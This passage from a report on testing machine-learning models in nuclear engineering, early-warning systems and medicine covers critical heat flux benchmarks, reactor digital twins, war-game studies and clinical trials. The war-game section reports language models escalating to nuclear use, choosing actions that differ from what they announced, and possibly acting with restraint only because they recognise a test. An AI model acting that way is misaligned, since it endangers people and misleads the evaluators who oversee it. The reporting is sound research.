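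Eight experiments on two nearly identical layouts cannot settle that. The simulation also needed a value for how strongly water mixes between channels, and the choice of value can change the predicted limit by more than 50 percent. Furlong and colleagues used one that an earlier study had optimised for this test bundle. So although the CHF models were not trained on bundle data, the complete calculation depended on measurements from the bundle.

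### Nearly 5,000 bundle experiments

In September, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models in the CTF Subchannel Code*. They applied models trained on tube data to 4,863 experiments on square bundles of 9 to 25 rods. They used a published formula for the mixing between channels instead of a value chosen to improve the critical heat flux predictions.

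They first measured how much the bundle cases differed from the tube data. In 67.0 percent of cases, each input lay within its range in the tube data. Only 48.7 percent of cases lay inside the convex hull of that data, or 35.6 percent when heated length was one of the inputs. The typical bundle case was about 29 times as far from its nearest training point as the training points were from each other.

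Diameter contributed most to this difference, accounting for about 48 percent of the average squared distance. For a tube, this input is the actual width, while for a bundle, CTF calculates an equivalent diameter from the shape of the channel between the rods. A third of the bundle cases had a larger value than any training tube, and even when a bundle and a tube had the same value, it measured different things. The test therefore combines a shift in the inputs with a concept shift.

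The next table gives the median error in percent, ignoring signs. The tube figures for the learned models are averages over 20 training runs.

| Method | Held-out tubes | Rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| Purely learned, without length | 7.6 | 20.2 |
| Hybrid with lookup table, without length | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| Hybrid with Bowring formula, without length | 7.7 | 28.7 |
| Purely learned, with length | 5.4 | 18.3 |
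| Hybrid with lookup table, with length | 5.1 | 21.8 |
| Hybrid with Bowring formula, with length | 5.5 | 20.6 |

Five of the six learned models beat the lookup table on bundles. They also beat W-3, an older formula made for bundles, which had a median error of 24.5 percent. The exception was a hybrid based on the Bowring formula, an older equation that was also poor on bundles. The models were therefore still of some use outside the hull, but their errors at least doubled.

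Tube results were a bad guide to which model would do best on bundles. The most accurate model on tubes came fifth of six on bundles, and the rank correlation between tube and bundle results for the learned models is only 0.14, though six models are too few for a precise estimate. A developer who picked the most accurate model on tubes would have had an error of 21.8 percent on bundles instead of 15.5 percent.

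Heated length seemed likely to be a shortcut. Le Corre and colleagues had warned that it correlates with CHF in the tube data without necessarily causing it, but nearly all the benchmark models used it. If it were purely a shortcut, models that used it should have done worse on bundles, especially with uneven heating. Adding length did hurt the hybrid based on the lookup table, but it helped the other two kinds of model. Models with length also generally did no worse under uneven heating, so the test did not confirm that length was a shortcut.

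An earlier group of models carried a clearer risk because they used conditions at the tube's inlet. They relied on the link between inlet and outlet in an isolated tube, and sideways mixing in a bundle breaks that link. These models had the lowest errors on tubes, and one had a mean error of only 2.9 percent on held-out tubes, but Furlong and colleagues left them out of both bundle studies.

### When a more accurate model is less cautious

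In the September study, every method's median error was negative, so each underpredicted CHF more often than it overpredicted. The February hybrid's unsafe tendency did not reappear. The two studies treated mixing differently and covered different bundles, and either difference could explain the change.

A model with a negative median can still make many unsafe errors. The best model had the median closest to zero and the most even balance of high and low predictions, yet 29 percent of its predictions were off by more than 25 percent in either direction. A plant that replaced the lookup table with this model but kept the same required ratio might become less safe, because the table tends to predict too low, which provides unplanned extra margin. The required ratio has to reflect how often, and by how much, a particular model predicts too high. Counting failure-free tests, as for a protection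 system, would not measure this, since nearly every CHF prediction is wrong by some amount.

### Hidden test sets for whole reactors

CHF is a single number, but operators also want models that predict how temperature, flow and power change throughout a reactor. Price, Riva and colleagues describe a benchmark for such models in *CTF4Nuclear* (May 2026). CTF here stands for Common Task Framework and is unrelated to the CTF program. They argue that developers usually choose their own datasets and have access to the test answers, and so can retrain a model until it does well. In CTF4Nuclear, an independent referee scores predictions on a hidden test set and publishes a ranking.

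Each method gets twelve scores: two for short and long forecasts, four for noisy data, four for limited training data, and two for operating settings absent from training, one with settings between those in the training data and one with settings beyond them. A perfect score is 100, predicting zero everywhere scores 0, and failing to produce a result scores −100. A further task, which has no published results yet, is to reconstruct the whole state of a reactor from a few sensors.

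The first results are from a simulated molten salt reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in a circulating liquid. The simulation varied the pumping and cooling in complicated ways to make the reactor hard to predict. Price and colleagues compared the methods with trivial baselines, one of which predicts that every future value will equal the last observed one.

| Method | Average of 12 | Long forecast | Settings between | Settings beyond |
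|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman | 70.97 | 31.12 | 43.36 | 42.56 |
| Repeat the last value | 62.67 | 71.79 | 94.03 | 90.65 |
| Reservoir computing | 57.22 | 87.44 | 86.08 | 83.75 |
| Moirai-2 | 47.24 | 72.54 | 94.79 | 93.29 |
| Sundial | 27.37 | 82.62 | 94.97 | 91.64 |

PyKoopman, which approximates complicated changes with simpler linear ones, was the only method to beat the last-value baseline on average. It won on nine of the twelve scores, one of them by only 0.02 points, but lost badly on long forecasts and on both kinds of new setting. Its lead depends on two tasks that involve removing noise from data, where repeating the last value makes little sense and the baseline scores 25 and −25. Without these tasks, the baseline would average 75.2 and PyKoopman 67.4.

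Other methods also have strengths that their averages don't show. Reservoir computing, which trains only the output layer of a network with fixed random connections, produced no result on two tasks with limited data. It averaged 88.7 on the other ten, well above PyKoopman. An engineer with plenty of data might reasonably prefer it.

### What a trivial baseline reveals

A score of 90 on unfamiliar reactor settings sounds impressive until it turns out that copying the last reading achieves it. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method gains:

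skill = (method's score − baseline score) / (100 − baseline score).

On settings beyond the training range, Moirai-2, a general forecasting model, has a skill of (93.29 − 90.65)/9.35, or 0.28. PyKoopman's skill is −5.1, much worse than assuming nothing will change. A skill near zero can indicate a weak method, but when nearly every method scores near or below zero, the test may be flawed.

Price and colleagues conclude that slow changes dominate this dataset. That makes it a poor test of whether a model would predict a sudden one. Suppose a temperature stays at 300°C for 99 readings and then jumps by 50°C. Repeating the last value gives 98 correct forecasts out of 99 but misses the jump. The sepsis program that never raises an alert is accurate for the same reason. Evaluators would have to score periods of rapid change separately to test a model meant to warn of accidents.

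The lookup table is a demanding baseline for CHF models because engineers already have it, and a new model must do better to be worth adopting. Beating a baseline that predicts the average CHF for every tube would be much easier and would prove little.

### Small rigs and simulated reactors

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or small experiments. CTF4Nuclear uses only simulated data for four of its five systems, which are a molten salt reactor, a microreactor, a fusion coolant and TRIGA, a real 250-kilowatt research reactor. For the fifth, an Italian test loop called DYNASTY, it combines simulated data with readings from real instruments. A separate NEA benchmark uses measurements from a research reactor at Purdue University.

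The CHF data are real measurements, but the NEA's public set comes from tests on single tubes under steady conditions, while conditions in an accident can change from second to second. The largest bundles in the September study had 25 rods, whereas the fuel assemblies that the February experiments imitated have a 14-by-14 grid of positions.

The CTF simulation failed to reach a stable solution for 72 bundle experiments, so Furlong and colleagues excluded them from every method's results. They made up only 1.5 percent of the total, but about 85 percent of them involved slow flow, where roughly one calculation in four failed. Flow through a reactor core also slows when its pumps stop, which is when the cooling limit matters most, so the test provides the least evidence for those conditions.

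## Simulators, research reactors and war games

Laboratories can heat a tube past its cooling limit and record the result, but researchers can't break a coolant pipe in a working power plant to test a diagnostic model. Because real accidents are so rare, most studies of AI for nuclear plants rely on simulators, according to *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning*. Small research reactors add data from real sensors and real neutrons, but not from accidents. War games are often the closest substitute for real experience in nuclear warning and command.

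### Training a model on simulated accidents

A full-scope simulator is a program that reproduces a plant closely enough to train its operators. To build a fault-diagnosis model, a developer chooses a fault, such as a broken coolant pipe, and starts it at a known moment in a simulated run. The simulator records temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels as they change, and the developer labels the recording with the fault. Repeating this for three kinds of accident, twenty sizes of break and ten starting powers would give 600 labelled runs. The developer then trains a neural network to name the fault from, say, the first two minutes of readings.

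*A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* explains that each type of accident has its own recovery procedure, so a wrong diagnosis leads operators to the wrong procedure and can cause several further errors.

The usual test holds back some of the runs at random, so it involves little extrapolation, as with the cooling-limit data. The developer must also keep each run whole. If the runs were cut into ten-second pieces and shuffled before the split, parts of the same accident would be in both the training and test data, and the model could score well by recognising the run.

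*Physical AI* (2026) classifies the ways simulation differs from reality. It is about robots, but the categories also fit reactors. In a dynamics gap, the simulator gets the machine's behaviour wrong, for example by closing a valve faster than the real one. In a distribution gap, the training runs leave out situations that occur in use. In an objective gap, success in the simulator does not mean success in reality. For example, a fault classifier might get full marks for a correct answer that arrives too late for the operators to use. More simulated runs could close the distribution gap, but they would not correct the valve's speed.

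### Noise, faulty sensors and unknown faults

Simulated readings are usually smoother than real ones. Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, warn that such differences may make a diagnosis model less accurate in a real plant. Even two simulators can differ in how far a tank's level moves after a fault and how quickly it recovers. To make real and simulated readings more alike, developers can smooth the plant's signals before the model receives them or add artificial noise to the training data. But smoothing may blur the sudden change that marks the start of a fault, and artificial noise helps only if it resembles the noise in the plant.

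Some studies have measured the effect of noise within a simulator. Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2024) with an anomaly detector for power plants. Its F1 score was 100 percent on clean simulated data and 94.58 percent with added noise. F1 combines precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, with recall, another name for sensitivity:

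F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the detector raised no false alarms on the noisy data, an F1 of 94.58 percent would mean that it missed about one anomaly in ten. Sun and colleagues chose the noise, so the result does not show how much worse the detector would perform on real plant signals.

Noise can also change which model is best. In a 2022 comparison that Kgolobe and colleagues describe, Racheal and colleagues trained three kinds of model to classify reactor accidents. A neural network and a decision tree both reached 98.8 percent accuracy, and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, reached 97.2 percent. On inputs with noise that imitated failing sensors, the decision tree and the support vector machine did better than the neural network.

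A broken sensor is harder to spot during an emergency than in normal operation, because all the plant's readings change drastically after a shutdown. In *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, Choi and Lee (2020) therefore injected artificial errors into simulated emergencies and trained a network to identify the faulty sensor. Injecting the errors lets testers check the network's answers, but only for the kinds of error they thought to inject.

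A fault missing from the training data causes a different problem. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) notes that classifiers often assign an unknown fault to a known class with too much confidence. A typical classifier gives each known fault i a raw score sᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all known faults).

These probabilities always add up to 1, with nothing left for "none of these". If a new fault produces scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three known accidents, the model gives the first accident a 94 percent probability. A developer can test for this by leaving one fault out of training and checking whether the system flags it as unknown. The result may depend heavily on which fault the developer leaves out, because one that resembles a known accident is harder to recognise as new.

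### From the simulator to a real core

The clearest measurement of how much worse a learned model performs outside the simulator comes from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It was the first US reactor licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that runs alongside the reactor and receives its measurements. One is a neural network that uses the positions of the control rods to estimate the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through each part of the core.

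The team trained this network on about 2,500 runs of a physics code. To check the network and the code against measurements, the team placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and calculated the neutron flux from the radioactivity it produced in the gold.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Network and physics code, whole field | 3.62% |
| Physics code and foil measurements | 6.75% |
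| Network and foil measurements | 17.81% |

The network's error was nearly five times as large against measurements as against the simulation, and the simulation's own error explains only part of the increase. If the network had also matched the simulation to within 3.62 percent at the foils, the two errors together could have reached only about 10 percent. The network must therefore have differed from the simulation by roughly 11 percent or more at those positions. Theos and colleagues found the network's largest errors, up to 70 percent in places, near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the field. The network was less accurate in the region where the team could take measurements than its average error over the whole field suggested.

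The team aimed for the twin as a whole to be more than 90 percent accurate. The twin's power estimates differed from the instrument readings by 9.2 percent on average, just meeting that goal, over an operating cycle in which the reactor twice rose to 65 percent power and shut down again. Theos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to possible errors in rod calibration and to errors passing from one model to the next.

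The real machine also revealed problems that a simulator would have missed unless somebody had programmed them in. An ultrasonic sensor that measured the position of a test rod picked up reflections from nearby objects, and the team had to move it. Encrypting and sending the data took about 390 milliseconds of the one second available for each update. The flux network was fast enough, but drawing its three-dimensional picture sometimes took longer than the time that remained. Operators may also handle the reactor differently under the same conditions, as *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) points out, and near-perfect synthetic data may not reflect this.

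### Adjusting PUR-1 from another state

In 2026, researchers remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how they linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. An automatic control loop first held the power steady by moving an auxiliary rod to reduce small fluctuations, without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod by hand. The team then made the loop more autonomous with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

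The experiment gave the AI little power to do harm. The auxiliary rod contains indium foils in a sealed plastic case and has only a small effect on the nuclear reaction. Theos and colleagues explain that data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, so the digital twin can send commands to the auxiliary rod but not to the three control rods. The reactor's safety systems kept full control throughout. The demonstration therefore tested fine adjustment during steady operation and provides no evidence about how the AI would handle a start-up, a fault or an emergency.

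The laboratory's announcement gives no figure for how steady the power was and does not report whether the learned model did better than the ordinary control loop. That comparison matters, like the last-value baseline in reactor forecasting, because the simpler method may already work well.

Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the work at Purdue, describes a related design for semi-autonomous control. Fixed rules first limit the actions the system may consider. A network forecasts the result of each remaining action, and a scoring program rejects any forecast to exceed a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. The Purdue team tested the system with noisier sensors and a small false offset in the readings. But the safety check depends on the forecast, so the program may choose a dangerous action if the network wrongly predicts that it will be harmless.

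### A benchmark made from shutdowns

The OECD NEA has turned PUR-1's records into a benchmark with three tasks. In the first, a model uses 800 seconds of readings to distinguish between two kinds of shutdown. In a "gang lower", operators drive the rods down together, while a scram is a rapid emergency shutdown. The second task uses shortened recordings to test how soon a model can tell them apart. In the third, the model forecasts how selected signals will change after a shutdown begins.

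The second task is closest to what an operator would need, because a correct answer after 13 minutes may be useless. The evaluation includes the false-positive rate as well as precision. First-phase submissions were due in September 2026 and a draft report in December. All the data come from one reactor, so even an excellent score, like a good held-out result from a single hospital, would not show that a model works elsewhere.

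### Badly inserted wires at SAFARI-1

SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor in South Africa, is much more powerful than PUR-1. At the start of each operating cycle, staff insert copper wires into the core by hand and run the reactor at about 1 percent of full power. A detector then measures the radioactivity at 180 points along each wire, which shows how the neutron flux varies with height. A badly inserted wire gives a misleading profile that staff may base decisions on.

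Kgolobe and colleagues used records from 92 cycles between 2009 and 2024 to automate the search for such profiles. For each of four positions in the core, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Because the training data included only normal profiles, the networks should rebuild abnormal ones badly. The system flags any profile whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

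The last column below gives the F1 score of a program that flags every profile, calculated from the share of the 92 cycles that experts labelled abnormal at each position.

| Position | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D5, near the centre | 0.889 | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.43 |
| E6, near the centre | 0.889 | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.30 |
| B3, at the edge | 0.692 | 0.562 | 0.621 | 0.34 |
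| H3, at the edge | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.50 |

At H3, the network missed half of the abnormal profiles and scored only a little better than a program that flags everything. This comparison is approximate because the published precision and recall do not quite fit the stated numbers of abnormal profiles, so the scored set may have had a different mix of normal and abnormal profiles. The scores may also be too favourable, because Kgolobe and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, apparently on the same profiles they used to report the result.

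Fewer neutrons reach the edge of the core, so the detector records fewer counts there and random noise is relatively larger. The relative error falls with the square root of the count, so doubling the counts would reduce it by about 29 percent. Kgolobe and colleagues recommend improving the measurements by about this much.

The SAFARI-1 results are far below the near-perfect scores on simulated plant data, but the tasks and models differ, so the gap does not measure how much performance drops between simulator and plant. The right answers were also less certain than in a simulation, where researchers know which fault they introduced. At SAFARI-1, experts had to judge the profiles by eye, and even they found some of the cases where the network disagreed with them unclear. All of the faults were in the measurement, so a good score would not show that the network could detect a fault in the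 reactor.

### What a small reactor leaves out

A research reactor can expose a model to real sensor noise, communication delays and operators' habits. It also allows experiments that no commercial plant would permit. But it reproduces only some of the physics of a power plant. PUR-1, for example, has 16 fuel elements in an open pool, and the water circulates by natural convection, without pumps. In one earlier experiment, the water near the surface warmed by about 1°C in five hours.

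A large power reactor produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, which pumps must carry away continuously. Changes in temperature and steam quickly affect the nuclear reaction, which in turn changes the temperature. Testing a controller at PUR-1 barely exposes it to this feedback, and does not expose it to a failing coolant pump, a turbine trip or a high-pressure pipe leak. SAFARI-1 comes closer in power, but its wire measurements take place at about 200 kilowatts.

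As with benchmarks, a failure on a small reactor is more informative than a success. If a model does well at PUR-1, its developer still has to test it on a simulator of the plant where it will be used, and then alongside the plant itself without letting it control any equipment.

### Piloting an assistant for plant staff

Language models have reached US power plants sooner than AI controllers because they work with documents. Atomic Canyon piloted its assistant, NIVA, before launching it to the US fleet in August 2026. NIVA does not help run the reactor, so its errors cannot directly affect equipment, but they can still affect the plant if an engineer copies a wrong limit into a maintenance plan.

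*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out which tests such a tool needs at each stage. Before deployment, automated tests can check whether it stays within its permitted tasks, but finding out whether it helps staff with their work requires trials with users. Both need checking again after launch, because the documents, the model and the way people use it can all change. Boring and colleagues give the example of MIRACLE, a small language model that searches public records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its developers compared several versions on general and nuclear questions, and studied users' trust.

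A pilot of realistic size cannot rule out many errors across a fleet of reactors. Suppose experts check 299 randomly chosen answers from an assistant and find no serious mistakes. By the formula for failure-free tests, this supports an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If staff at each of 94 reactors asked 100 questions a day, an error rate just under that limit would produce about 94 serious mistakes daily. The calculation assumes that staff at other plants ask the same kinds of questions as those in the pilot.

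### The false alarm of September 1983

Warning systems for nuclear attack rest on even less real evidence than reactor models. Engineers could base Sizewell B's simulated demands on well-understood physics and plant measurements. But no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the record contains only quiet periods and false alarms, and nobody can measure how reliably a warning system would detect a real attack.

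On 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet satellite system, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, still reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

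The satellites viewed US missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the hot exhaust of a rocket would stand out against the darkness of space. Shortly after the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like exhaust. Brightness was a shortcut that indicated a launch under the conditions the designers had allowed for, but not under this alignment. Adding more test images from other times of year would not have revealed the problem. A similar error occurred in October 1960, when a US radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack.

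A modern image classifier could fail in the same way if its training data contained launches and ordinary backgrounds but no such reflections. Like a diagnosis model given an unknown fault, it might assign the reflection to a known class with high confidence. Petrov's reasons came mostly from outside the satellite data and included the low prior probability of such an attack. Suppose a system detects every attack, the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The probability that an alarm is real is then about 0.1 percent. The prior here is invented, and it would be higher in a severe crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous.

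Testers can search for unusual alignments of sun, cloud and satellite, but they cannot list every natural event that might resemble a launch. A second sensor that works on different physics, such as radar, also protects against false alarms from events they missed. However, radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, so waiting for it leaves less time to decide.

### Language models in simulated crises

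A warning system estimates what has happened, but a language model might also advise leaders on what to do. Researchers have no real nuclear decisions on which to test such advice, so they have had models play national leaders in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model described the consequences. The three scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular trigger.

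All five models, which are now obsolete, escalated in some runs, often suddenly, and tended to build up their weapons. Nuclear strikes were rare. The least restrained model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and no company would offer that version as an adviser. The results also depended on the scoring, which gave a de-escalating action −2 points and a nuclear one 60, so it took 30 de-escalating actions to cancel one nuclear strike. This weighting reflects how serious a strike is, but the same average score could come from one catastrophe or many minor provocations.

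Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could make an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

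At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever surrendered or made concessions, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 percent of those with a fixed end. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

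If the 21 games were independent samples, the 95 percent interval for the rate of nuclear use would run from about 76 to almost 100 percent. That interval applies to further runs of the same game with the same rules and models, not to how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The rules gave players a contest to win and many nuclear options, and no real people suffered if a city was destroyed. The models had also learned from fiction and strategic writing in which crises tend to escalate, so they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

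### From a game to a real crisis

People also know that a war game is not real, but this does not necessarily make them reckless. Reid Pauly (2018) found that American officials and experts who took part in Cold War games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The artificial setting alone therefore cannot explain the behaviour of Payne's models. However, the human games had different rules and scenarios, so the results are not directly comparable.

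For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of players. The two groups agreed broadly but differed in many individual decisions. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model can thus reproduce a group's average choice without representing how different people would reach it.

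Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth (2024) asked models for free-form advice in a military crisis and measured how much the answers varied. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could change the advice more than randomness in the model's replies did. A military that tests a model on one version of a briefing therefore learns little about the advice the model would give on a reworded one.

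These games are best suited to finding conditions that change a model's behaviour, such as a deadline, an accident or a different phrasing. Testers can vary one condition at a time and repeat the game hundreds of times, which they cannot do with senior officials. If a model recommends a nuclear strike on weak evidence in a game, that is a good reason not to use it for such advice. Restraint in the same game is weaker evidence that the model is safe to use, because it may recognise the exercise as a test, and a real crisis may involve something the game did not include, such as sunlight on clouds triggering a false missile warning.

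## Trials with clinicians and patients

Tests on stored records do not show how people will respond to a model or whether it will receive its data in time on a working ward. Developers can find out both in three steps, each giving the model more influence over patients' care.

| Step | Who sees the output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers only | Whether the model works on live data as they arrive |
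| Observed pilot | Staff or patients, under supervision | How people use the model, and any obvious dangers |
| Randomised trial | Staff or patients in one group but not the other | Whether the model makes patients better or worse off |

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a finished model runs on current patients while their clinicians treat them as usual, without seeing its output. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) list problems that may not show up in past data. A model may rely on a value that appears in every finished record but that staff have not yet entered when the prediction is due. The software may also miss eligible patients, or return its answer after the doctor has chosen a treatment.

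STEP is a program for running silent trials in pathology departments. It looks for new cases on a schedule, sends each tissue slide to the model and logs every failure. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE, which predicts from an ordinary slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The log shows how many cases the system caught and how long each answer took, which a test on stored slides would not measure.

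*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely at this step. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The table shows the results for the version that used only images.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
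| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, images re-saved as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which do not. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's ability to rank patients, but the original threshold still gave far too many false alarms.

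Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial's data to find the remedy, so they needed a second trial to test it fairly. About 11 percent of the kidneys in that trial were obstructed. At the sensitivity and specificity in the last row, only about one in five kidneys that the model flagged would have been obstructed.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site found to be true. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). It quotes one of the reviewers, who wants the trials to become mandatory.

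The terminology also varies. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, give "shadow trial" as another name for a silent trial. But *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses "shadow-mode" for a test on 493 past admissions. Such a test cannot reveal missing data or late answers.

Some models are easier to check than others. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital, using 1,052 admissions over six months (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). They could check each prediction once the child was discharged. The kidney model's predictions had to be checked against decisions to operate, which may come months after the scan and depend partly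 on the surgeon.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had a sensitivity and specificity above 90 percent in laboratory tests. Emma Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses had previously sent retinal photographs to specialists and sometimes waited weeks for a reading, while the system could give a result within minutes.

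In the first six months, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade reliably. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a slightly blurred image that they could read themselves. Under the rules, the patient then had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work to travel for no medical reason.

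Slow connections caused further delays because each image had to be uploaded to a remote server. At one clinic, the internet went down for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

The laboratory accuracy applied only to images that the system accepted. If disease was equally common among accepted and rejected images, a system that accepted 79 percent of images and had 90 percent sensitivity would itself have detected about 71 percent of cases (0.79 × 0.90). For patients whose images were rejected, detection depended on what the clinic did next. Google's team later arranged for a specialist to review rejected images, without changing the model.

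In a later study of patients at nine Thai clinics, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the model detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The laboratory results had therefore predicted the model's accuracy on usable photographs well, but not how many photographs would be usable.

### Pilots under supervision

In an observed pilot, people use the model's output while someone stands ready to intervene. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients by text. One hundred patients at a Boston practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat on a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient became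 very distressed or the advice could cause harm. After each chat, the doctor corrected any errors with the patient.

No chat met the criteria for stopping. By the formula for failure-free tests, 100 safe chats give 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous ones is below about 3 percent. The practice had also excluded many patients who might have been harder to interview safely, including those who had an emergency or a mental health complaint, were pregnant, didn't speak English, or couldn't use a computer instead of a phone.

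AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75 percent. Assessors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own clinicians, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had matched or beaten doctors in earlier tests with actors, so those tests gave a fair idea of its diagnostic skill. But the clinicians received AMIE's diagnoses before they saw the patients, so the comparison is not fully independent. The pilot also had no group of patients without AMIE, so it could not show whether anyone was better off.

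Live use can also reveal faults in how a model behaves over time. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction from BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Doctors complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the log for 212 admissions, 16.5 percent of alarms did come in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the team stopped sending alarms during that hour.

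The log also contained evidence of a more dangerous fault that staff had not noticed. BEACON's estimate of a patient's risk fell as the latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff have no alarm to complain about when the system misses a deterioration, so supervision alone might never have uncovered the fault.

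### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the gap between a model alone and a model with a user. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine facing such a situation at home, name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor.

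The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better overall than the control group, most of whom used search engines, and they did worse at naming conditions. People who used search engines named the conditions more than 40 percent of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When the models worked alone, their advice on what to do was also much weaker than their diagnoses, so a hospital that looked only at the 94.9 percent score for diagnosis would still have overestimated them.

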